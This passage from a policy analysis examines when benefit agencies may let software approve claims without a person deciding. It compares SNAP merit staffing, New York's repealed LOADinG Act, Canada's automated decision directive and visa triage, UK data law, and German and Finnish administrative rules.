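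In Texas, a bot compares SNAP cases with two sets of death records. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it automatically updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action. Software may therefore take the first step toward ending a benefit, although it may not grant one. This difference is hard to justify by the risk to the applicant, because a living person wrongly listed as dead has much more to lose than someone who gets food aid by mistake.

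A system with a learned confidence score is AI under USDA's definition, which covers machine-based predictions, recommendations and decisions. The state would therefore need approval even if caseworkers decided every case. In its request, the state would have to explain how the design reduces bias and how the system would affect access to the program and the duties of merit staff. It would also have to summarize how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit the system's individual actions when someone appeals. USDA requires this auditing in addition to certification by merit staff.

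Automatic approval of new SNAP applications therefore doesn't comply with federal rules, because the software would determine eligibility, which USDA reserves for merit staff. USDA bases this restriction on the Act itself, so ordinary approval of the technology wouldn't be enough, and the state would need a demonstration waiver.

A state could still use the same software to prepare files and have a merit worker certify each one. If the invented agency's 60,000 highest-scoring cases took five minutes each, that would be 5,000 hours of work a year, or about three full-time employees. This is cheap, but automation bias could easily affect a five-minute review. Skipping this step would also save less in SNAP than elsewhere, because a merit worker normally has to interview the applicant anyway.

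### Does the staffing rule apply to software?

USDA's position is clearer than the law behind it. As Ho and colleagues explain, the Act requires merit standards for the personnel "utilized in undertaking such certification", and the regulation bars volunteers and others outside the state agency from certifying applicants. Neither provision mentions software. A USDA-commissioned study concluded that a merit worker must "make the final decision on every case", but the regulation doesn't contain the words "final decision".

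A state could argue that the rule limits which people may certify households but doesn't require that a person do it. The history gives this some support. Congress first required merit staffing in 1939, for programs such as unemployment insurance, after reports that political appointees were incompetent and that payments were weeks late. It extended the requirement to food aid in 1977. The concern about political appointees doesn't apply to software. The regulation also exempts some groups from merit staffing, including disaster victims and households in rural Alaska, so certification by a civil servant can't be essential in every case. Certification by civil servants doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Blake reports a national payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, counting both overpayments and underpayments.

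The main problem with this argument is that software usually comes from a vendor. If a contractor's employees may not determine eligibility, it would be odd if the contractor could do so by selling the state a model. The state's staff might not be able to check how the model reached its results. This objection is much weaker if the state's own merit staff wrote the rules, tested them and can explain each result, but few agencies have the people to do that. On balance, USDA's reading is safer to design for, though a court might not adopt it.

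The federal regulation on major changes, however, covers "substantial increased reliance on automated systems" for work that merit staff used to do. So USDA expects automation to take over some of this work, and the regulation only requires states to report it. The 2025 memo says bots must comply with the merit staffing rules, but it doesn't explain how a bot could comply with a rule about hiring.

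Unemployment insurance has a similar problem. In January 2021, the Department of Labor told states that only merit staff could determine benefit eligibility, but its 2012 handbook allows some automated determinations. A state with a long queue of claims has to decide which document to follow. Ho and colleagues would prefer agencies to show through evaluation that staff and software work well together, but SNAP law doesn't currently allow this as an alternative to certification by merit staff.

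### Recent federal proposals

A USDA notice of January 7, 2026 proposed collecting extra data on bots and on the use of non-merit staff, according to PRIA's *USDA Refines SNAP Change Reporting for States* (2026). States would report every quarter, from the quarter before a pilot or launch until a year after full implementation. This would help USDA notice if a new system made benefits harder to get, but it wouldn't change who may certify a household.

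Other proposals would loosen the staffing rules. The federal Office of Personnel Management has advised that states may choose their own staffing methods where no other statute or regulation requires a specific one. SNAP has such a statute, so the advice doesn't settle what states may do in that program. USDA said it was reviewing how the advice and the statute interact, and in the meantime it invited states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff carry out certification.

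In April, the anti-hunger advocacy group FRAC (2026) criticized a separate proposal to stop counting the use of contractors as a major change. FRAC warned that this would make it much harder for USDA to enforce merit staffing.

These proposals concern contractors, and none would allow software alone to certify a household. But they could help a state that wants automatic approval. Once USDA accepts that people outside the civil service can certify households, it can no longer object to software just because it isn't a civil servant. It would need other grounds, such as accuracy or the lack of anyone who can explain a decision.

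### New York's definition of meaningful human review

The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), or LOADinG Act, became law in December 2024. It defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by one or more people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functionality and were trained to use it. Reviewers also needed "the authority to intervene or alter the decision under review", including the ability to approve, deny or modify it.

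Section 402 barred state agencies from using an automated system in delivering a public assistance benefit unless the system was "subject to continued and operational meaningful human review". The act covered fixed rules as well as learned models, so an agency couldn't have avoided the requirement by using simpler software.

It is unclear whether automatic approval with a later audit would have complied. The definition refers to controlling a process, which fits system-level oversight. It also covers decisions "recommended or made by" the system, so the legislature evidently expected some systems to make decisions. But a person can alter "the decision under review" only if someone is reviewing a decision, and nobody reviews any of the invented agency's 60,000 decisions on the day of approval.

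The words "continued and operational" suggest a middle position. Staff who sampled approvals every week and could open any case and reverse it would probably have met the definition. An outside auditor who visited once a year and wrote a report would not, because the auditor would have no authority over individual decisions and no role while the system was running. No court had the chance to rule on this.

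The act was unclear about whether it covered federal programs. Its definition of a public assistance benefit excluded "any federal program that is administered by the federal government or the state", which seems to leave out SNAP and Medicaid, two of the largest programs in the state. But section 402 also applied to any function that had a material impact on a person's rights or welfare, or that affected a statutory right, and it didn't repeat the exclusion. A SNAP applicant could therefore have argued that the duty covered her case. The state would have replied, reasonably, that this reading left the exclusion with hardly any effect.

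The act named unemployment benefits among the benefits it covered, but states pay them within a federal framework, so their position under the act was also uncertain.

### How New York repealed the requirement twice

The main provisions were due to take effect a year after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act. Ten months before they were due, on February 14, 2025, she signed an amendment, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The amending bill, A433 in the New York State Assembly, deleted the definition of meaningful human review, the duty in section 402 and the definition of public assistance benefits. The act's remaining rules on automated decisions covered only tools for employment decisions, such as hiring, pay and promotion, and agencies only had to publish a list of these tools.

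In April 2025 the act's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced a new bill, S7599. Its first version restored the full ban on using automated systems without human review and extended it to local government (New York State Senate, 2025). The union New York State United Teachers (2025) supported the legislation because it wanted human judgment to take precedence over automation where public employees make important decisions.

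The final version was much weaker. The identical Assembly bill, A8295-D in the New York State Assembly (2025), kept the definition of meaningful human review but dropped the ban. It required an impact assessment, signed by someone responsible for human review, before an agency used an automated tool and at least every two years afterwards. The section on impact assessments referred to tools "permitted under" section 502 with human review, but section 502 now only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. The bill therefore did not clearly require the human review it defined.

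The bill passed the Senate by 59 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 143 to 2, and the governor signed it on December 19, 2025 (LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025)). On February 13, 2026, she signed another amendment, S8831 (BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026)), which repealed the entire article containing the definition and the impact assessments (New York State Senate (2026)). The review and assessment requirements never bound any agency (Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*).

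The New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision-making In State Government* (2026) shows that the part of the State Technology Law that once held the duty now contains definitions and two sections on disclosing employment tools. The LOADinG Act therefore no longer requires anyone to review an automated benefit decision, and the exemption from that duty for federal programs is gone too. An agency that relies on the 2024 act, or on the act signed in December 2025, will get the current law wrong.

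### What New York still restricts

Another provision that still affects automatic approval requires the state to keep a public inventory of its agencies' AI systems, including those that influence decisions on eligibility for government benefits. This makes the systems more visible but doesn't require anyone to supervise them.

The rule on public employees' work is a much bigger obstacle. Under section 80 of the Civil Service Law, the use of an AI system may not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to that system. The 2026 amendment extended this protection beyond state employees to county and city employees, who handle most applications for food and cash aid in New York. The protection expires on July 1, 2028.

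If caseworkers now decide all 100,000 applications and a learned model starts to approve 60,000 of them, the agency has very probably transferred an existing duty, even if nobody lost a job and the agency hired excellent auditors. The rule has no exemption for federal programs, because it depends on who does the work, not who funds the benefit.

The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants governments to use more AI, argues that the law stops AI from doing almost any task civil servants now do, but that reading may be too broad. The law's definition of an AI system excludes basic automation and rule-based systems with predefined triggers, so it might not cover a program that only compares income with a legal limit. An agency launching a completely new benefit might also have room to automate, since no employee yet does the work and the legislature deleted an earlier ban on transferring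 future duties. The law's limits are still unclear, as the Manhattan Institute found no published rulings or other record of formal disputes under it.

New York's employment rule and SNAP's merit staffing rule both keep people in the process without ensuring that they oversee the software. A caseworker who accepts every recommendation after ten seconds still performs her duty and belongs to the civil service, so an agency can satisfy either rule with reviewers who have no time to disagree with the system. The definition New York repealed was better in this respect because it required reviewers to understand the system and have the power to change its decisions.

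### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government requires a person to be involved in an automated decision when the decision could do enough harm. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied since April 2019, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, revised it in June 2025. The directive is an administrative policy, not a statute. It binds federal departments, so it covers Employment Insurance but not provincial social assistance.

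Each automated system gets one of four impact levels, based on how strongly its decisions are likely to affect people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and how hard those effects would be to undo.

| Level | Likely impact | How lasting the effects are | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | The system |
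| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

Under the directive, "the final decision must be made by a human" at levels III and IV. Automatic approval does not meet this requirement, even with a very good audit, because the decision has already taken effect when the auditors see it. Approving cases in batches, as managers did in Wisconsin, would be a weak substitute, because the directive concerns administrative decisions about clients.

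Automatic approval with a later audit meets the directive at levels I and II. The department still has to tell applicants that the decision is automated, explain it meaningfully, tell them how to challenge it, and monitor the system's outcomes. An audit is a sensible way to monitor outcomes, so a department that never reviewed its automatic approvals could break the directive even at level I. Canada's immigration department already uses a related design for some visitor visas, in which software approves applicants' eligibility and officers decide whether to admit them.

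A small one-off payment that the department would never reclaim looks like level I or II. A disability pension is more likely to be level III, because the recipient may depend on it for years and could face a large debt if the department later decides the approval was wrong. An agency that pays both should assess them separately instead of averaging them into one moderate score.

Departments determine a system's level with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which they must complete and publish before the system goes into production. Some questions add points for risk. A system with up to 25% of the possible risk points is at level I, and the upper limits for levels II and III are 50% and 75%. Other questions add points for safeguards, such as consultation and checks on data quality. If a department gets at least 80% of the available safeguard points, the system's risk score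 is reduced by 15%.

This deduction can remove the need for a human decision. Suppose a benefit system has a risk score of 56%, which is level III. With enough safeguards, the score falls to 0.85 × 56% = 47.6%, which is level II, and the system may decide alone. The deduction makes some sense because good safeguards make mistakes less likely, but they don't make it easier for a pensioner to repay three years of benefits after a mistake. An agency whose system reaches level II only because of the deduction should be wary of treating human review as unnecessary.

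### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. These came into force on February 5, 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an agency must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling.

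The Act doesn't explain what makes human involvement meaningful, but the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, sets out what it expects in its AI guidance. A reviewer's involvement must be active rather than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and must weigh it alongside other relevant factors. The regulator developed this advice under the old Article 22, but it fits the new wording well. Ministers can also make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful, so the test could change without a new Act of Parliament.

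The invented agency's approvals would clearly be solely automated, as they are under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. A later audit doesn't change this, because an auditor who reads a file in April has no part in a decision made in March.

In the UK, however, this no longer makes the decision unlawful in most cases. While the EU's Article 22 requires a benefits agency to find a law that authorizes solely automated decisions, the UK now generally permits them as long as the agency provides safeguards. For every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement, Article 22C requires measures that:

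- give the person information about the decision
- enable the person to make representations about it
- enable the person to obtain human intervention
- enable the person to contest the decision.

A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant effect on the person. As in the EU, this wording does not limit the definition to refusals, and only the separate rules for law enforcement refer to adverse effects. The agency should therefore inform all 60,000 people it approves automatically. Caseworkers could probably manage the requests for human intervention. If 1% of these people asked for it, caseworkers would have 600 extra files a year. Most requests would presumably come from people who thought their payment was too low.

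These safeguards help applicants but do very little to protect public money. The agency would still need an audit to find wrongful approvals, even though Article 22C doesn't mention one.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on health data or other especially sensitive information. The agency needs the person's explicit consent, or it must show both that the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest and that the decision is either required or authorized by law or necessary for a contract. For national benefits, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 may well provide the legal authority. It allows a computer to make decisions that would otherwise fall to the Secretary of State, provided that an official is responsible for its operation. A local council with its own hardship fund couldn't rely on that provision and would need another legal basis before automatically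 approving people because of an illness.

### The four rules compared

The New York row describes the 2024 text because current state law has no equivalent duty.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | When the person must act | What powers the person needs | Automatic approval with a later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP merit staffing | Certifying a household for food aid | Before certification | A civil servant's authority to determine eligibility and the benefit amount | Fails without a demonstration waiver |
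| New York's LOADinG Act (2024 text, never in effect) | A state agency's use of an automated system for benefits, or where it affects rights or welfare | While the system is operating; unclear whether before each decision | Authority to approve, deny or modify the decision, with training and an understanding of the system | Would probably have passed if reviewers could reverse approvals |
| Canada's directive | An automated decision by a federal department at level III or IV | Before the decision is final | Authority to make the final decision | Passes at levels I and II, fails at III and IV |
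| UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision, if the applicant asks | Authority and competence to reconsider the decision and change it | Passes with safeguards; stricter conditions for health and other sensitive data |

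## Choosing which decisions a system may make alone

An agency that may legally automate decisions still has to choose which ones to automate. Many designers start with a simple safeguard, which is that the system may approve applications but never refuse them. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies a version of this to humanitarian aid, where the software may queue households for human review but may not reject any. The safeguard guards against wrongful refusal, the most obvious way for such a system to hurt someone. But an approval can also hurt the person who gets it, and the people the system doesn't approve may be worse off than before.

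### How Canada approves visitors' eligibility

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has run an approve-only system for temporary resident visas since 2018. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), the department began with online applications from China and India and added a model for all other countries in January 2022. The design is close to a threshold system and unusually well documented, although a visa isn't a public benefit.

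A visa applicant has to pass two tests, and the software approves only the first, eligibility. Eligibility covers the conditions of the visa, including whether the visitor will leave Canada when it runs out. The second test, admissibility, covers matters such as security, criminal records and health.

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes how the system sorts applications. Rules written by experienced visa officers first pick out complex files, such as those with signs of a criminal record or a child travelling alone who needs a consent letter, and send them straight to an officer. A second set of rules, which machine learning derived from past applications, sorts the remaining files into three tiers. In Tier 1, the simplest, the system approves eligibility without an officer. A typical case is a returning traveller with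 a good record. Officers decide everything in Tiers 2 and 3.

The learned rules form a decision tree, a branching series of if-then questions. Staff can read it, unlike many learned models. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that lawyers, policy experts, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before use, and that the system can't adopt new rules on its own. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

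An officer then checks the admissibility of every Tier 1 applicant and makes the final decision on the visa. The officer can overturn the system's approval of eligibility, but Nalbandian found that the department told officers not to reopen eligibility unless something relevant came up while they checked admissibility or the passport. So a person decides every visa, but normally no person examines whether the applicant meets the visa's conditions. The official decision-maker for all these eligibility approvals was a Director General, who had approved the officers' rules in advance and, like Wisconsin's managers, was accountable for cases he or she had never seen.

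A benefits agency that copied only the first half of this design would have less human involvement than Canada does, because most benefits have no separate admissibility check where an officer might notice a problem.

### The redirected sample

Every day, the department sent 10% of the Tier 1 files to officers for full review. The officers didn't know that the model had already found these applicants eligible, so its finding couldn't influence them. The department then compared the officers' decisions with the model's. From the launch until February 2020, the two matched 99% of the time, which was the department's target. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) confirms that some approvals still went to full review in 2022, but doesn't give the percentage.

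This check is better than an ordinary audit in one respect, because the officer reviews the file before anyone issues the visa. In the invented agency, redirecting 10% of the 60,000 highest-scoring cases would send caseworkers 6,000 more files, raising their load from 40,000 to 46,000 a year. If 2% of both the redirected and the remaining high-scoring cases were wrongful approvals, and the caseworkers made no mistakes, they would stop 120 before any payment. The other 1,080 would still go through. About 5,880 eligible people, chosen at random, would also wait longer for their money.

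The 99% figure is less informative than it looks. It measures agreement with officers, who also make mistakes. The people who reviewed the model noted that refusals were a fairly small share of past decisions, so a system that approved files at random would also agree with officers most of the time. The check also covers only files that the model approved, so a model that sent every applicant from one country to the slow queue could still reach 99%.

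### What the impact assessment and the peer review found

Canada's impact questionnaire put the visa system at level II, so the software may decide alone. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, examined the completed questionnaire. Only nine of its 65 questions on risk require a written explanation. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) reported bias tests, audit trails and a log of overrides, but much of this isn't public. IRCC rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can only approve applications.

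The same reasoning appears more fully in the department's assessment of two related tools, which approve eligibility for work permits using only rules written by staff. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes the effects of a decision as reversible because a refused applicant can reapply within 90 days or go to court. It adds that the tools never refuse anyone and so cause no negative impacts. This answer covers only refusals, which the tools can't issue. It leaves out the effects of a wrong approval and of any longer wait for a person the tools didn't approve.

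The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visa model's method in 2018. It called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining every three months. It also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. That was sensible, especially since an official involved in the project told Nalbandian that a model nobody could interpret would have performed only slightly better.

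The review evaluated the modelling but not how officers handled the files afterwards, so it was narrower than this praise suggests. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review also predates Canada's directive on automated decisions and doesn't cover everything in it. Nalbandian adds that a government body was in effect reviewing the government.

### What applicants see

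Das and colleagues compared these documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration. Applicants tried to work out the criteria from each other's results. They asked how much money in the bank was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up, and whether a family should apply together or separately. One person wrote that the published processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth, but they had already received one refusal and she feared a second refusal would hurt their chances later.

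The study is good evidence that the department is transparent to auditors but not to applicants. Its evidence about the software is much weaker. Only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160, were specifically about temporary visas, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. Applicants described the whole visa process and couldn't tell whether the sorting had affected them. Das and colleagues argue that the system speeds up easy cases and does little for the rest, which is plausible, but they didn't measure waiting times by tier.

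IRCC told New Canadian Media, for its article *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that its tools are mostly rule-based and don't make or alter decisions. Yet IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists the visa tool under "Automated decision making" and describes it as automatically approving eligibility. Immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari told the outlet that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted their file, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether it played a role.

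### The case for approving only

The argument for the safeguard is still strong. An applicant who gets what she asked for sooner has no reason to complain. IRCC found that officers and software together could assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster. For someone waiting for money to buy food, a delay of a few weeks can matter more than a small risk of error. Caseworkers also gain time for difficult cases, so people whom the system doesn't approve may benefit too.

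Administrative law already treats grants and refusals differently, which saves effort where people are least likely to need protection. Germany's Social Code Book X (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *SGB X*) governs procedure for social benefits. Under section 35, an authority doesn't have to give reasons to the extent that it grants an application, unless the decision interferes with someone else's rights. Under section 24, it normally has to hear a person only before it interferes with her rights.

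But they cover only the part of an application that the authority grants, and an award that is too low grants only part of the application.

### Awards that are too low

Suppose the mother in the first example earns €1,600 a month and states this on her form, but the software misreads her pay stub as €1,900. Her benefit falls by 30 cents for each euro of income, so the system approves her application but awards her €90 a month too little. The agency counts her case as a successful automatic approval. She may never notice the error, because she doesn't know the formula and expected to be approved.

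The Canadian system offers no evidence on this problem, since eligibility for a visa is a yes-or-no question.

Under section 44 of Book X, a German authority must correct a decision that wrongly withheld benefits, even after the appeal deadline has passed. But it pays arrears for at most four years, counted back from the start of the year in which it makes the correction. If the mother discovers the mistake after seven years, she permanently loses part of what she was owed. She can demand written reasons for the award, but only within a year of receiving it.

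An agency can prevent many of these mistakes with a test borrowed from section 24, which lets an authority skip the hearing if, among other situations, it doesn't depart from the applicant's own factual statements to her disadvantage. Similarly, an automatic approval system may use the facts she declared, or facts that are better for her, but must defer the case if it would rely on worse ones. The misread pay stub would then go to a caseworker, because €1,900 is worse for her than €1,600.

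The test doesn't help an applicant who forgot to claim a childcare deduction. Section 20 requires the authority to consider all circumstances that matter to the individual case, including those in the applicant's favor. Software that only looks for reasons to doubt a claim will not do this, so the designers also have to build checks for missing deductions.

### Approvals that the agency reverses

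A benefit approved by mistake can leave the recipient in debt, unlike a Canadian visitor visa approved by mistake. A family that received €300 a month by mistake for 14 months may owe €4,200. Unless the law bars the agency from collecting, as in Wisconsin, the family may end up worse off than if a caseworker had refused the application at the start.

She may also have missed other help. A person who gets one benefit often doesn't apply for another, and by the time the agency reverses its approval, the months she could have claimed for may have passed. Under section 28 of Book X of Germany's Social Code, if someone didn't apply for a benefit because she was claiming a different one, and she then has to pay that one back, a late application can be backdated by up to a year. She has to file it within six months after the end of the month in which the repayment decision becomes final. Even then,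 a mistake that lasts three years can leave her without two years of the other benefit.

A promise never to refuse a claim is incomplete if the agency can later reverse an approval and reclaim the money. The agency could keep the promise by changing only future payments, unless the applicant deliberately gave false information. If the law doesn't let the agency waive the debt, it should automate only benefits where a possible debt would be small, or approve claims for short periods.

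### The people who are not approved

Every approve-only system divides applicants into a fast group and a slow group. The slow group is worse off than before only if the agency uses the saved time elsewhere. If the invented agency kept only enough staff to read 35,000 of the 40,000 files deferred each year, the backlog would grow by 5,000 cases a year. About 2,650 of those would be from eligible people, even though the system had never refused anyone.

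Who ends up in the slow group depends on what the designers count as routine. IRCC's simple cases include certain applicants whom it approved to visit Canada in the past ten years. Past approval probably predicts eligibility well, but relying on it also passes on any unfairness in the earlier decisions and gives the fastest service to people who have already succeeded once. In a benefits agency, the same approach would favor people renewing a claim over a first-time applicant who lost her job last week, although her need may be more urgent. Das and colleagues note that the visa assessment refers to bias testing for gender but hardly addresses nationality or financial means.

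Caseworkers may also become suspicious of applicants whose cases are deferred. IRCC trains its officers that a missing automatic approval is not a reason to refuse, but their experience can suggest otherwise. In the invented agency, for example, 47% of the deferred cases come from ineligible people. A caseworker who becomes warier is right that many of these applicants are ineligible, but the added suspicion harms those who are eligible.

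The redirected sample can help here too. Officers in the visa system don't see the model's analysis, and some of the files they review in full are ones the model approved, so they can't be certain whether the model approved a given file. In the invented agency, mixing in 6,000 high-scoring cases would lower the share of ineligible people in caseworkers' files from 47% to 41%. The work-permit tools lack part of this protection because a spreadsheet shows officers how the tool sorted each application.

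An agency can check whether it is harming deferred applicants by comparing how long they wait with how long applicants waited before the launch, and how often caseworkers approve their cases with how often they approved similar cases before it. The 99% agreement rate measures neither. The agency needs both comparisons separately for groups such as immigrants, first-time applicants and self-employed people.

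### Decisions that require discretion

Even a fully favorable approval may be unsuitable for automation if the law requires someone to exercise judgement. An official has discretion if the law permits several outcomes and lets her choose between them, as when an agency "may" pay a hardship grant. German law has a related concept, the margin of judgement, which applies when a legal term is so open that courts leave part of its application to the authority. Applying an income limit involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

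Automating discretionary decisions can be a problem even when the applicant gets the money, because discretion exists so that someone can consider facts that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. If software grants hardship payments to everyone who resembles past recipients, people with unusual hardships always have to wait for a caseworker, although the payment exists mainly for them. Nobody can explain why one family got the payment and its neighbor didn't, except by saying that the first looked more like past recipients.

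Canada automates some decisions that require judgement. Its immigration act makes a person's temporary status depend on whether "an officer is satisfied" that she meets her obligations, which include leaving on time, and no fixed rule can establish what a visitor will do in three months. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) answered "yes" to a question about judgement or discretion in the questionnaire for its work-permit tools. It relies on section 186.1 of the act, which allows an electronic system to make a decision. Germany and Finland are more restrictive about automating decisions of this kind.

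### Germany's section 31a

Germany has a general rule on automated decisions by public authorities and a separate one for social benefits. The general rule, section 35a of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz* (reproduced by Lexmea), permits a fully automated decision only if another legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

The rule for social benefits, section 31a of Book X, has applied since January 2017 and is looser. An authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means if there is no reason for officials to handle the individual case. The authority doesn't need a further provision permitting automation, and section 31a doesn't mention discretion. The section's second sentence requires the authority to consider facts the applicant has stated that matter to her case and that the automatic procedure would not pick up.

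Section 31a seems to rule out automatic discretionary grants, because the need to weigh one person's circumstances is a very clear reason for an official to handle the case. One could argue the opposite, since the legislature excluded discretionary decisions from automation in another act but not in this one. But section 35 supports the stricter reading. Reasons for a discretionary decision must show the considerations that guided the authority, and a successful applicant can demand reasons within a year. If no official weighed anything, the authority would have no considerations to report.

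A high confidence score is some evidence that a case is ordinary, but it isn't enough by itself to show that there is no reason for an official to step in. The wording of section 31a doesn't exclude learned models, but a model scores only the fields it receives, and the reason to involve an official may be in a note that says "my husband moved out on Tuesday". The second sentence of section 31a covers this situation. An agency would have to send every application with a free-text comment or an unusual attachment to a caseworker, or use software that reliably finds the relevant facts in the comment or attachment.

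The safest design under section 31a uses fixed rules to establish that the applicant meets each legal condition, and uses the learned score only to hold cases back. A caseworker would review an application that satisfies every rule but scores 0.60, as well as one that scores 0.99 but fails a rule. Replacing the rules with the score would be much harder to defend, because the score only estimates whether the applicant meets the conditions.

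Section 31a may also serve as the national law that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, but this is less certain because its only safeguard is the duty to consider additional facts. An agency would have to argue that the general protections elsewhere in Book X provide the remaining safeguards.

### Finland's 2023 rules

Finland added a chapter on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. The Government linked the bill to the aim of using digital tools to process and decide applications for social security benefits. According to Finnish Customs, the rules took effect on May 1, 2023, and authorities had until October 31, 2024 to adapt existing systems. Customs describes the legislation as allowing automated decisions despite the GDPR's prohibition.

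Section 53e of the act, in an English translation from Finlex, Finland's legal database, makes the need for discretion the main limit on automatic decisions. An authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-specific consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, a caseworker could decide whether an applicant had good cause to leave her job, and the software could then check her contributions, calculate the benefit and issue the decision. *Automated decision-making*, from the Finnish pension insurer Varma, describes the same limit.

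Under the Finnish act, an authority may refuse an application automatically if a fixed rule settles the case, but the applicant can then demand a correction free of charge, and a person must decide that request. Canada's department doesn't let software refuse at all. An advantage of the Finnish approach is that applicants who clearly don't qualify learn this at once and can look for help elsewhere.

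The act doesn't require a free correction route if the decision approves the applicant's claim and doesn't concern anyone else. An award that is too low shouldn't qualify for this exemption, because it doesn't approve the whole claim. The exemption may conflict with Article 22 of the GDPR, which appears to cover favorable decisions and gives people a right to human intervention. An agency would be wise to offer the correction route to everyone. Whether or not it does, it must tell applicants that the decision was automated.

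Finnish rules very probably don't allow a decision to be based on a learned confidence score. Section 53e requires the decision to rest on processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law and considered in advance. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher at the University of Helsinki, describes the bill as limited to rule-based automation. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, doesn't use learning AI for its automated decisions.

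Canada's decision tree is a better test of the Finnish rule than an opaque score. Machine learning found its rules, but people reviewed and adopted them before use, so an agency could say it had considered them in advance. But a rule that substitutes a good predictor for the legal condition doesn't apply the law, even if it is easy to read. A previous visa is a good sign that someone will leave Canada on time, but it isn't the legal condition. Likewise, "received this benefit last year and has the same employer" may predict eligibility for a food benefit very well, but legal eligibility depends on this month's income. An agency could still use machine learning to find rules if it kept only those that restate a legal condition.

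Using a score only to hold cases back from automatic approval should be easier to reconcile with the Finnish act, since the processing rules would still determine each automatic decision. But the act doesn't clearly address this use, and an authority as cautious as Traficom might avoid it.

Canada makes a similar distinction in practice. Two of the department's listed programs, the electronic travel authorization and the emergency program for Ukrainians, can complete an approval without an officer, and both use only rules written by officers. When the department uses learned rules to approve eligibility, an officer still makes the final decision.

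### A procedure for sorting decisions

An agency can sort its decisions by asking four questions about each type of outcome. It should do this before it sets any threshold, because a high confidence score doesn't make a decision suitable for automation.

1. **Is the outcome fully favorable?** The applicant must get the full amount for the full period, based on facts no worse than those she declared. Otherwise a caseworker decides. Finnish law also permits refusals under fixed rules, but an agency that uses them has left the approve-only design and needs human review on request.
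2. **Does any condition require discretion or judgement?** If so, a caseworker must decide that condition first, and the software may then do the rest. The agency can also replace part of its discretion with a general rule, such as granting the heating payment to every household that has a disconnection notice and a child under three. It must still send unusual cases to a person.
3. **Can the agency correct a mistake without leaving the recipient worse off?** It can if it changes only future payments, or if the sum is small and it writes off the debt. If a reversal could create a large debt or cost the person another benefit, a caseworker should decide before payment starts.
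4. **Does the approval take anything from someone else?** Both the German rule on reasons and the Finnish rule on corrections treat approvals differently if they affect another person. So should the agency.

The last question matters most when money is limited. Suppose the invented agency had a fixed fund that could pay for only 60,000 awards. The automatic approvals would use up the fund before caseworkers had opened most of the deferred files. The 21,200 eligible people among them would get nothing because other applicants were approved faster, even though the software had refused no one. The agency could avoid this by holding all awards until a common date, or by reserving part of the fund for deferred cases.

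The table applies the questions to invented benefits and assumes that the law permits automation.

| Decision | Fully favorable | Discretion | Correcting a mistake | Effect on others | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off heating grant of €100 with an income limit | Yes | None | Agency writes it off | None | System |
| Monthly food benefit, calculated from declared income | Yes | None | Future payments only | None | System |
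| The same food benefit, calculated from a higher income than declared | No | None | Arrears, if anyone notices | None | Caseworker |
| Unemployment benefit after the applicant quit her job | Yes | Good cause for leaving | Future payments only | None | Caseworker on good cause, then system |
| Disability pension | Yes | Judgement of ability to work | Large debt possible | None | Caseworker |
| Child benefit that both separated parents claim | For one parent | Depends on living arrangements | Hard | Other parent loses | Caseworker |
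| Grant from a fund that runs out | Yes | None | Agency writes it off | Other applicants lose | System, after a common deadline |

The answers can reduce coverage considerably. If a quarter of the invented agency's 60,000 highest-scoring cases required judgement, the system could approve only 45,000 on its own, and coverage would fall from 60% to 45%. Caseworkers would have to examine at least one condition in each of the other 15,000, however high its score.

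## Setting and testing the approval threshold

Suppose that all 100,000 of the invented agency's applications are for the monthly food benefit, which the system may approve alone. The agency set the threshold for approval at 0.95. Whether that is sensible depends on how often approvals at that score are correct and on the consequences of a mistake.

### What a score can and can't tell an overseer

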